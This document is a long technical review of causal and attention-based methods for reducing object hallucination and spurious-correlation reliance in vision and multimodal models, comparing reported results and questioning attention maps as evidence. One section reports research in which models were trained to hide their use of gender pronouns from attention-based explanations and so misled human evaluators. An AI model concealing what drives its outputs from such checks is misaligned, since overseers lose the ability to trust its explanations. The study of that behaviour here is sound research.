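Models such as LLaVA-1.5 answer questions about images in free text and sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. CATT reduced it in captions by retraining the captioner, while newer methods try to reduce it without training.

*Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces CausalMM, which treats the expectations a model has learned about images and language as confounders of its attention and output. CausalMM runs the model again with random, uniform, reversed or shuffled attention, then favours the words that normal attention makes more likely than the altered attention does.

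*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Owl, a method that adjusts the balance between attention to the image and attention to the text. In its causal graph, the image affects the output through visual attention, and the text affects it through textual attention. The graph also includes hidden expectations that influence each kind of attention.

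Yu and colleagues call these expectations confounders, but in their graph the expectations affect the output only through attention. No back-door path connects attention and output, so there is nothing to adjust for. CausalMM's graph contains such a path because language expectations also affect the output directly. Neither case requires an adjustment formula, since researchers can set a model's attention weights directly. This intervention shows how attention affects the model's words, but it doesn't show which features cause the correct label.

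Owl works in four steps:

1. In each layer, it divides the average attention per image token by the average attention per text token.
2. It compares this ratio with a threshold, which Yu and colleagues set using 2,000 samples with invented objects. By default, 80% of the invented words fall below the threshold.
3. It computes two predictions for the next word, one with more attention to the image and less to the text, and one with the opposite change. Both changes should be stronger when the ratio is below the threshold. (The printed formula makes them weaker, apparently because of a sign error.)
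4. It combines the predictions by giving each word the score (1 + λ) log p₁ − λ log p₂, where p₁ is its probability with more attention to the image, p₂ is its probability with more attention to the text, and λ is 0.2.

Suppose the probabilities of "racket" and "football" are 0.30 and 0.10 in the first prediction, and 0.10 and 0.40 in the second. "Racket" is three times as likely as "football" in the first prediction, and combining the two predictions raises this ratio to about 4.9.

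Yu and colleagues tested Owl on 500 photographs from MS COCO. The table compares Owl with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next word, and with PAI, an earlier method that also increases attention to the image.

| Model and method | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects named | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy | 47.4% | 16.4% | 108.7 |
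| LLaVA-1.5, PAI | 31.8% | 10.3% | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CausalMM | 35.8% | 12.3% | 87.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Owl | 26.2% | 8.1% | 98.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, greedy | 34.2% | 8.8% | 79.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, PAI | 24.8% | 9.3% | 65.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, CausalMM | 27.8% | 9.6% | 67.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, Owl | 21.2% | 6.2% | 73.6 |

### More attention to the image, shorter answers

Yu and colleagues found that increasing visual attention alone reduced hallucination but also shortened the output. Increasing textual attention had the opposite effects. This makes the first measure in the table harder to interpret, because a shorter caption can contain fewer invented objects simply by naming fewer objects. If each named object has a 5% chance of being invented, about 40% of captions with ten objects will contain at least one invented object, compared with 34% of captions with eight.

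On MiniGPT-4, PAI and CausalMM reduced the percentage of captions with an invented object but slightly increased the percentage of named objects that were invented. Owl improved both measures, so shorter captions can't fully explain its gain. Its captions were still 7% to 9% shorter than those from greedy decoding across the three models tested.

Too much visual attention can also cause new errors. *V-ITI* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered "One" to a counting question but switched to "Two" when its attention to the image became excessive.

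Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs for each model, so typical results may be worse. They varied Owl's settings but did not remove its components one at a time, so it is unclear how much the second prediction contributes.

Two studies of similar methods give reason to check where reported gains come from. These methods use contrastive decoding, which compares a model's normal prediction with one from a deliberately worsened input or computation. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes the gains on yes-or-no questions to a general shift in the answers and a rule that makes the model almost always choose the most likely word. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), captions scored as well or better when random noise of similar size replaced the difference between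 the two predictions.

Bendre and colleagues tested three other methods, not Owl or CausalMM. Owl did much better than greedy decoding, so greedy decoding can't explain its results. Replacing the text-focused prediction with noise would still be a useful control.

### What do invented objects measure?

Spurious correlations can cause hallucination, as when a model mentions a fork because forks often lie next to cake. Models can also hallucinate for other reasons. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, study models that accept a false statement in the user's question even though the image contradicts it. They locate attention heads that promote this error and others that resist it. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes another cause, which is that unnecessary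 attention to the system prompt leaves less for the image and the question.

In this line of work, "causal" often refers to experiments on a model's internal parts rather than to adjustment for a confounder. For instance, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) measures the effects of routes within attention heads and uses the measurements to reduce the influence of language priors.

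POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a picture, helps separate some of these causes. The absent objects it asks about are chosen at random, because they are common, or because they often appear with objects in the picture. The last group comes closest to testing training-distribution bias, so a method that reduces this bias should help most on those questions.

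Of three models, Owl fits this pattern only on LLaVA-1.5. Compared with greedy decoding, it raised that model's score by 10.3 points on the co-occurring objects and 6.6 points on the random ones. The corresponding gains were 16.8 and 17.6 points for MiniGPT-4, and 3.2 and 3.3 points for Shikra. On these two models, Owl seems to reduce errors in general rather than specifically reducing reliance on co-occurrence.

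Hallucination scores also miss some of the bias. A model that writes "man" because it detects a snowboard makes no visible mistake when the photograph shows a man, as COCO photographs of snowboarders usually do. The caption measure also doesn't count wrong actions, such as "riding" for a person driving a carriage. Yu and colleagues' test on COCO photographs is in-distribution, like CATT's caption tests.

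### Depth as part of the mediator

*Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces CERES, a method that adapts a pretrained model to first-person video. Given a phrase such as "knife used to cut carrot", CERES marks the pixels that belong to the knife in use.

The causal graph has two confounders. Common pairings of objects and actions influence both the phrase and the correct answer, and camera motion and hidden objects influence both the video and the answer. Liu and colleagues use back-door adjustment for the first and front-door adjustment for the second.

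The back-door step averages the embeddings of all verb-noun pairs in the fine-tuning data, weighted by frequency, and adds the result to the phrase's embedding. The added vector is the same for every phrase, as in the confounder dictionaries without attention. The weights match the back-door formula, but the derivation assumes that the phrase and the verb-noun pair contribute separately to the score, so the adjustment can't correct for an interaction between them.

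For the front-door step, Liu and colleagues build the mediator from image features and depth estimates. The depth features serve as the attention query and so determine which image features the model selects. The researchers expect depth to be less sensitive to motion and occlusion, but a pretrained network estimates it from the same frames, so blur or a hand in front of the object can affect the estimate too. The researchers acknowledge that the front-door conditions are difficult to verify formally.

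CERES uses the previous five frames as the other inputs x′ to average over, assuming that the distribution of frames barely changes over such a short period. These frames usually show the same room, hands and object as the current frame. Averaging over such similar inputs leaves most of the confounding in place, as the earlier numerical example showed.

Liu and colleagues tested the components on ordinary validation videos from VISOR, a dataset of kitchen activities. Overlap measures how well the marked area matches the correct one. The combined score also reflects whether the model correctly recognises that an object is in use.

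| Version | Overlap for objects in use | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No causal modules | 59.9% | 69.9% |
| Constant vector only | 61.2% | 71.4% |
| Depth added by a simple network | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| Depth-guided attention | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Depth-guided attention and previous frames | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Full CERES | 64.0% | 72.4% |

Adding depth without the causal design produced 2.2 points of the 4.1-point gain in overlap, but only 0.6 of the 2.5-point gain in the combined score. The previous frames, which stand in for the front-door sum over x′, made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

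CERES also outperformed ActionVOS, the system without CERES's causal modules, under distribution shift. On videos with objects or actions absent from the training data, overlap was 60.0% for CERES and 55.3% for ActionVOS, a slightly larger lead than on the full VISOR test. On two other datasets, with no further training, CERES led by 2.8 and 1.8 points, both smaller leads than on the full VISOR test. The individual components were not tested on these shifted data.

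### Sorting image patches by class

*Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods mostly look for confounders in the background, although other objects can also mislead a classifier. In the paper's causal graph, an image's overall content influences both its patches and its label. The proposed method, EMCM, uses a pretrained detector to extract patches from the training images, then clusters them. It treats a cluster as causal if one class supplies a large enough share of the patches, and as a confounder otherwise.

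The classifier then attends to a dictionary of the causal clusters and subtracts features based on the confounding ones. But a pattern can be specific to one class without being causal. If bare ground appears almost only behind birds, EMCM will classify ground patches as causal. It could also classify wings that several bird species share as confounders.

All the tests were in-distribution. On VireoFood-172, EMCM raised accuracy from 88.51% to 92.45%, averaged over three runs. A version that used the extracted patches without either causal step reached 90.45%, about half the gain. The remaining improvement shows that the causal steps help classification, but it doesn't show that EMCM has separated causes from spurious cues.

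### Can a model create its own instrument?

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines back-door adjustment with instrumental variables, another tool from causal inference. Its system, DCI, answers questions about medical images. DCI's causal graph treats imaging methods and question wording as observable confounders, and unrecorded patient characteristics as hidden ones.

DCI represents the observable confounders with a dictionary of 64 image-region clusters and common medical terms. This approach has the same mismatch with the back-door formula as the earlier dictionaries that used attention, although Xu and colleagues describe the attention weights as estimates of the overall frequencies.

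An instrumental variable changes the input for reasons unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the input. A lottery for a medical treatment is an example. Suppose winning raises the chance of receiving the treatment by 0.5 and the chance of recovery by 0.1. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, it raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

DCI computes its instrument from the image and the question because it has no external source of randomness, such as a lottery. Another part of the network computes a vector that is meant to represent the hidden confounder. Training strengthens the link between the instrument and the combined image-question features, and weakens the instrument's links to the confounder vector and to the answer.

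This does not guarantee a valid instrument. The confounder vector is only the network's estimate, and a patient characteristic that affects the image can also affect an instrument computed from that image. A useful instrument should also be related to the answer through the input. If winning the lottery were unrelated to recovery, the estimated treatment effect would be zero. DCI computes its final answer from features derived from the instrument, so weakening the instrument's link to the answer conflicts with the main task.

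The modules nevertheless improved accuracy on three in-distribution tests:

| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither causal module | 78.3% | 83.0% | 59.9% |
| Dictionary only | 80.9% | 85.8% | 63.9% |
| Instrument only | 81.4% | 85.2% | 61.1% |
| Full DCI | 82.5% | 88.6% | 66.4% |
| Random dictionary | 76.5% | 83.6% | 59.4% |

The random dictionary removed nearly all of the benefit or lowered accuracy below the baseline, so the dictionary's contents matter, as they did for CCIM. Xu and colleagues did not test a version with the same extra layers but without the causal losses or dictionary.

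Xu and colleagues also tested DCI on SLAKE-CP, a shifted test in which answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. DCI scored 52.9%, compared with 49.2% for DeCoCT, an earlier method that trains on counterfactual examples. It led DeCoCT by the same 3.7 points on the ordinary SLAKE test (88.6% to 84.9%). Its lead over M3AE, which has no causal component, grew from 5.3 points on SLAKE to 7.5 on SLAKE-CP. This larger lead is some evidence that DCI is more robust, but the systems differ in other ways, and Xu and colleagues did not test DCI on SLAKE-CP with individual modules turned off.

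## Does changing where a model looks remove the bias?

Papers on causal attention often support their claims with attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of an image. Wang and colleagues also scored the maps, reporting that CaaM raised attention accuracy from 69.73% to 78.37% with the convolutional network. Attention on the object does not by itself show that the model bases its prediction on the object, though the papers imply that it does. Attention weights only describe how a layer mixes vectors, and the prediction also depends on what those vectors contain and what the rest of the network does with them.

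### How information bypasses the attention weights

A transformer layer adds its attention output to each token's existing vector. This residual connection carries that vector's information past the layer, whatever the attention weights are. Many vision transformers classify an image using a class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches. If an early layer adds information about the ground to the class token, that information can remain there even if a later layer attends only to the bird.

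Tokens also take in information from one another in early layers. Once the token for a wing has attended to the ground, its vector contains information about both. A later layer can then get information about the ground from the wing token, even though that layer's attention map shows only the wing.

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a wing patch has a weight of 0.9 and a ground patch has a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the wing's value vector would add 0.2 to the score for "bird" and the ground's would add 5. The wing then contributes 0.18 and the ground 0.50, even though the map shows 90% of the attention on the wing.

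Conversely, a token can attract attention without carrying much meaning, as attention sinks do in language models. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such outlier tokens dominate the attention maps of several modern vision transformers.

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) shows how one token can attract attention from many others. The dot product of a query and a key grows with the length of both vectors, so a token with a long key tends to get high scores from every query that points in roughly the same direction. In a toy task, the researchers added a misleading cue that marked the right token in about half of the training examples. In failed runs with standard attention, the keys for that cue grew longer and the model never learned the reliable pattern.

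Attention on the object doesn't guarantee a robust prediction either. In a photograph of several macaws, a standard vision transformer attended mainly to a few of the birds. When Govindarajan and colleagues covered that region with noise, the model misclassified the image, although other macaws were still visible.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Language-processing researchers debated the same inference in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared each word's attention weight with how much a model's output changed when that word was removed. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text in both directions, the correlation averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts.

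The agreement was much better for a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.65 for this model and 0.37 for the LSTM. We would expect this difference if mixing information between words makes attention harder to interpret.

Jain and Wallace also replaced a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and often got almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the replacements emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times.

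In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1-score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

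Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processed words separately. It detected diabetes in medical records with an F1-score of 0.753, compared with 0.404 when all words were weighted equally. The attention weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. But the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result can't show whether those words were reliable or spurious.

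Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, answered the objection about trained models by training some that hid their reliance on certain words. They added a penalty for attention to those words:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention to the chosen words)

In one task, a model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the pronouns determined the label. BERT gave the pronouns 80.8% of its attention. After training with a penalty on this attention, it gave them less than 0.001% but was still right in 99.9% of cases. A version trained without the pronouns was right in only 72.8%, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

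The researchers identified two of the workarounds. With its attention to the pronouns set to zero, an LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its vectors for neighbouring words already carried the pronouns' information. A model that couldn't mix words before attention instead gave the pronouns longer vectors, which compensated for their small attention weights.

In a related task, models used gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. Three people who saw the original attention weights judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the manipulated weights, they judged that gender had influenced none, although the model still relied on it and was about as accurate as before.

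These experiments show that training can change a model's attention without changing what the model relies on. They don't show that attention maps are usually misleading, because ordinary training doesn't include this penalty. CAT's attention loss could in principle also change only the attention, so its results on the shifted test are better evidence than its attention weights.

### Can attention weights reveal a causal graph?

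Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, argue that a high attention weight shows only that two tokens are related, and that the relation may arise through a third token or a hidden confounder.

The method starts with the last attention layer, whose output is Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V the values. It compares this layer with a linear causal model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own disturbance. In that model, a matrix of total effects multiplies the disturbances, much as A multiplies V. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ.

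The method uses this matrix to calculate the correlation between each pair of tokens, then checks whether that correlation remains when other tokens are held fixed. Suppose the class token has a correlation of 0.8 with "bad" and 0.4 with "pizza", and the two words have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The link through "bad" alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between the class token and "pizza". Holding "bad" fixed therefore leaves no correlation between them, so the method removes their direct connection. Repeating these checks produces a set of causal graphs that all fit the correlations.

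Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to find small groups of words whose removal would change BERT's classification of a film review. For 60-token reviews, these groups averaged 3.53 words, compared with 13.14 for a search based directly on attention weights. The graphs therefore helped identify influential words, though confirming their influence still required changing the input.

The theory behind the graph needs strong assumptions, including that a causal model generated each input sequence. Rohekar and colleagues use the central limit theorem to justify treating the values as uncorrelated, but that theorem describes the shape of a distribution and doesn't make the values of different tokens independent. Earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens, so their values are probably correlated.

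Even a correct graph of this kind would not show that a model is unbiased. If a classifier relies directly on the ground to recognise birds, an accurate graph of its behaviour should connect the ground to the prediction, but it would not determine whether the ground should influence the label.

### Removing patches one at a time

Kang and colleagues measured how much their vision transformer, ViT-B/16, relied on the background by intervening on its input. The model divides an image into 196 patches. They removed each patch in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. Because a transformer accepts inputs of different lengths, they could delete the patch's token instead of painting over the patch, which might have introduced a new misleading pattern.

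They then compared patches inside and outside a human-drawn box around the object. The maximum index is the largest drop caused by removing an outside patch divided by the largest drop caused by removing an inside patch. If these drops are 0.06 and 0.10, the index is 0.6. A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. The average index is the same ratio calculated from the average drops.

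The test used 38,775 images from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those where the box covered almost the whole image. It compared three versions of the same network. One learned from labels, and the other two began without them. DINO learned by matching the outputs of a teacher network, and MAE learned by reconstructing missing parts of images.

| Index | Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
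|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All three models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | At least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average | All three models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average | At least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On images that all the models classified correctly, DINO depended much less on outside patches than the label-trained network and MAE. The training method can therefore change how much a model relies on the background, even when the attention layers have the same design. Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images involve more spurious features. The maximum index supports this for all three models, but the average index was lower on the harder images for the label-trained network and MAE.

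They repeated the analysis using attention maps instead of patch removal. On images that all the models got right, the correlation between the two versions of the average index was 0.81 for DINO, 0.33 for MAE and 0.23 for the label-trained network. An attention map may therefore be a reasonable guide to one model but a poor guide to another with the same architecture.

Removing patches one at a time can miss a model's reliance on the background. If 80 patches show the ground and any one of them is enough for the model to recognise it, removing one changes nothing, so the index could be close to zero even for a model that relies heavily on the ground. Removing the whole background would reveal the dependence.

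The box is also an imperfect boundary, since it can contain background and some labels refer to things it only partly covers. As a check, Kang and colleagues added noise to either the whole object region or everything else in 4,375 images. In 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and index, the noise test and patch removal agreed on whether a model relied more on non-object features. The result for an individual image can therefore depend on how researchers remove the information. None of the networks used causal attention, so the study doesn't test whether CATT or CaaM reduces reliance on the background.

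### Steering relevance towards object parts

Patch removal only diagnoses the problem. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tried to correct it by fine-tuning a model to assign less relevance to the background and more to the object. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, extended the idea to specific parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. Their method, CFT, has four steps:

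1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual features for each class.
2. An image model, Grounded-SAM, marks these features in the training images.
3. A method called AttnLRP traces the classifier's score back through its layers to calculate the relevance of each patch.
4. Fine-tuning increases relevance inside the marked areas and reduces it elsewhere.

AttnLRP accounts for the attention weights and other parts of the model, including the layers between attention operations. For relevance values Φ between 0 and 1, the loss averages −log Φ inside the marked areas and −log(1 − Φ) outside them, with more weight on the second term. Another loss reinforces the class the model already predicts. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

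Elisha and colleagues tested CFT on five shifted benchmarks: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds, poses and viewpoints), ImageNet-R (art and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and SI-Score, which varies an object's location, rotation and size. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B in an experiment that also tried masks of the whole object:

| Test | Original | Whole-object masks | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
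| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 81.53% | 80.25% | 82.57% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.09% | 24.12% | 26.05% |
| ObjectNet | 35.12% | 41.70% | 42.29% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81% | 35.95% | 36.69% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.47% | 36.01% | 36.28% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.36% | 38.13% | 38.60% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.18% | 46.31% | 46.82% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.65% | 61.40% | 61.94% |

The gains were much larger on most of the shifted tests than on in-distribution data, as one would expect if the models relied less on context. They were smallest on sketches, which usually have little background. Most of the improvement under shift came from whole-object masks, and marking individual parts added relatively little.

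CFT also improved accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.31 points for the fine-tuned classes and 7.98 for the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.06 and 6.49. The networks had apparently learned something more general than where to find the parts of particular objects.

The gains in the main results are much larger, but they don't fit these figures. According to the project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 33.26% to 54.28%. When the paper splits the classes into two groups, the same network scores 43.51% on one and 41.01% on the other. Its overall accuracy should lie between those two numbers, as the 42.29% in the table does. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, since the reported standard deviation of the 54.28% score is only 0.82 points.

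In another experiment, fine-tuning without the loss that preserves the model's predictions gave an accuracy of only 17.96% on ImageNet-A, barely above the original 16.09%. Elisha and colleagues explain that fine-tuning without such a constraint produces maps that closely match the masks but severely damages accuracy. A model's maps can therefore match the masks more closely with little gain in robustness.

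Removing the loss that increases relevance inside the marked areas barely changed ImageNet-A accuracy, from 24.11% to 24.10%. Removing the loss that reduces relevance elsewhere lowered it to 19.14%. On these photographs, suppressing the surroundings seems to matter more than emphasising the marked areas. The experiments did not test random masks, which would show how much of the gain depends on where the masks are placed.

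The shifted benchmarks also don't isolate the background. ObjectNet changes the pose and viewpoint as well, and the SI-Score tests vary the object itself.

### Changing only the context

A more convincing test would put the same object in different contexts and measure the prediction. The researcher would set the context directly, so the comparison would need no adjustment formula. The following invented example shows the probability of "bird" for two models:

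| Image | Ordinary model | Model with causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on ground | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Same bird on water | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Same ground without the bird | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Moving the bird to water lowers the probability by 0.35 for the ordinary model and 0.07 for the second. The last row, with the bird removed, is necessary because a model that always answered "bird" would also be stable across contexts. Removing the bird lowers the probability by 0.40 for the ordinary model and 0.77 for the second, so the second model depends more on the bird and less on its surroundings.

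Editing can leave visible edges or unnatural lighting, so the test should also move the bird to a different patch of ground. If that changes the prediction as much as moving it to water does, the editing itself may be causing the change. The bird's size, position and pose should stay the same throughout, and the test should cover many objects and contexts, including contexts rare or absent in training. To attribute an improvement to causal attention, researchers would also need a control model of equal size and several training runs.

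## Do simpler remedies or ordinary training do as well under shift?

Ordinary training can produce a transformer that relies on causes, without any special attention layer. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer and data from a minimal causal chain. The spurious features in this setting are effects that come later in the chain. For example, a chest drain is an effect of a collapsed lung, so a network that diagnoses collapsed lungs from drains will miss untreated patients.

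The result requires strongly correlated causal features. Under what Zhang and colleagues call the dominant-coordinate condition, training involves two linked processes. In "occupation", the weights along the main causal direction grow quickly while the others stay small. In "crowding-out", the attention scores shift towards the causes and away from their effects. Gradient descent then converges to a predictor that uses almost only the causes.

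A simpler, linear model helps explain why correlation matters. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent learns each main direction in the data at a rate proportional to the variance along it. Suppose ten causal features, such as the shapes of a bird's beak, wings and feet, each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The direction they share has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the model learns it about nine times as fast as a single unrelated feature with a variance of 1. A linear model would still pick up a useful spurious feature later, so explaining the result requires both this head start and the shift in attention.

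The same arithmetic could favour the wrong features if dozens of patches show the same ground, since those patches are also strongly correlated and may form the dominant direction. In CaaM's causal graph, the ground is a confounder rather than an effect of the label, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. Zhang and colleagues observed the process in simulated and real data, including images and text, but conclude only that ordinary training can lead to cause-only prediction under suitable conditions.

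*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) shows that variety in the training data can determine whether a one-layer transformer learns a general rule or a shortcut. In its task, a special trigger token appears twice, and after the second trigger the model must copy the token that followed the first. If the triggers are always five places apart, copying the token four places back works throughout training. The paper proves that the model learns such a positional shortcut when the distances between triggers are too uniform, and fails on new contexts. With enough variety in the distances, the same training procedure produces the general rule.

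### Does pretraining explain the robustness of vision transformers?

An early study of real images also found that the outcome depends on the data, in this case the data for pretraining. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

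| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on 1.3 million images | Pretrained on 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, wide ResNet-50 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

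The small and base transformers beat every convolutional network when pretrained on the larger dataset. All three transformers pretrained on the smaller dataset did worse than every convolutional network, and making them larger barely helped. The data augmentation in pretraining also differed between the two groups of transformers, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference.

Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both water and land, which comes close to changing only the context. Among correctly classified birds, the base transformer gave the same answer on both backgrounds for 93.9% when pretrained on the larger dataset and 71.9% when pretrained on the smaller one. Visible edges around the pasted birds are less of a concern here than in most edited photographs, because the Waterbirds training images were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

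The transformers seemed to do well because they learned more from the few counterexamples. When the researchers removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, the convolutional network's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, while the transformer's fell more slowly. Longer training also helped, because accuracy on the counterexamples kept rising until about 50 passes through the data, whereas average accuracy stopped improving after about 30.

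Ghosal and colleagues also credit global attention, because worst-group accuracy dropped when they restricted patches to attending only to their neighbours. But they imposed this restriction after training, so the network had to use an attention pattern it had not been trained with. The drop may reflect that mismatch rather than global attention's ability to resist spurious cues.

Later results weaken the case for transformers in particular. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 88.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with similarly large pretraining. Across dozens of networks, it reports no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Pretraining is therefore a more likely reason than architecture that the causal methods in the TSCNet study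 helped a vision transformer less than a ResNet50.

Waterbirds is also a poor test of whether a method learns better features, because the larger pretraining set includes many Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ConvNeXt, trained only a new final layer on balanced data, and reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before training that layer raised accuracy only to 94.3%.

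### Reweighting the groups or retraining the last layer

If researchers know the background of each training image, they can break the correlation between background and label without changing the attention layers. Group reweighting gives each combination of label and background the same total weight in the loss, so the background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. On Waterbirds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land then account for a quarter of the total weight instead of about 1%. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

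Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, requires even less. It replaces the final linear layer of an ordinarily trained network with a new one, fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The rest of the network stays fixed.

Izmailov and colleagues compared these methods on Waterbirds using a pretrained ResNet-50:

| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained last layer |
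|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Ordinary training had therefore produced features that could identify the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining that layer was enough to match group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no method that used group or class weights beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer.

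CATT and CaaM are meant to improve a model's features. Higher accuracy under distribution shift doesn't establish that the features improved, because better weights in the final layer could produce the same gain. Retraining the last layer of both the causal model and its baseline on balanced data would help separate the two explanations.

The figures are not directly comparable with those for most causal methods. Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, and last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, which usually means labelling the backgrounds of some images, whereas CaaM needs neither. The baselines also differ. The causal network by Mao and colleagues was much less accurate than group DRO on the worst Waterbirds group, but it started from a weaker baseline and improved on it by slightly more than group DRO did on its own.

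Last-layer retraining can't recover features that the network never learned, and on Waterbirds a ResNet-50 without pretraining did much worse than a pretrained one. On satellite images from later years than the training data, the best network reached only 50.6% accuracy in the worst region. On chest X-rays, retraining the last layer often didn't help, apparently because ordinary training had already weighted the features well.

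Data augmentation gave mixed results. Mixup, which had come close to CaaM on ImageNet-A, helped on Waterbirds but lowered worst-region accuracy on the satellite images from 42% to 30%. Covering random parts of the picture worsened results on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a random block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which encourages the network to use the background.

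### Adding attention after ordinary training

Most convolutional networks average each feature over all positions in the image just before the final layer. A feature that responds to both birds and water then becomes a single number, and the last layer can't keep the part that came from the bird. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace this average with an attention module that can give each position a different weight. Their method, DAR, has three steps:

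1. Train an ordinary convolutional network on the full training set.
2. Replace the averaging step with attention, using several learned queries and no information about position.
3. Train only the attention module and the final layer on a small balanced set, leaving all earlier layers fixed.

Chew and Wang tested how much networks rely on each image in a pair, where a photograph of an object determines the label and a handwritten digit is the spurious cue. They replaced one image at a time and measured how much the output changed. If replacing the object changes the output by 0.6 and replacing the digit changes it by 0.2, the object's share of the total change is 75%. The object's average share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% with DAR. It was 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

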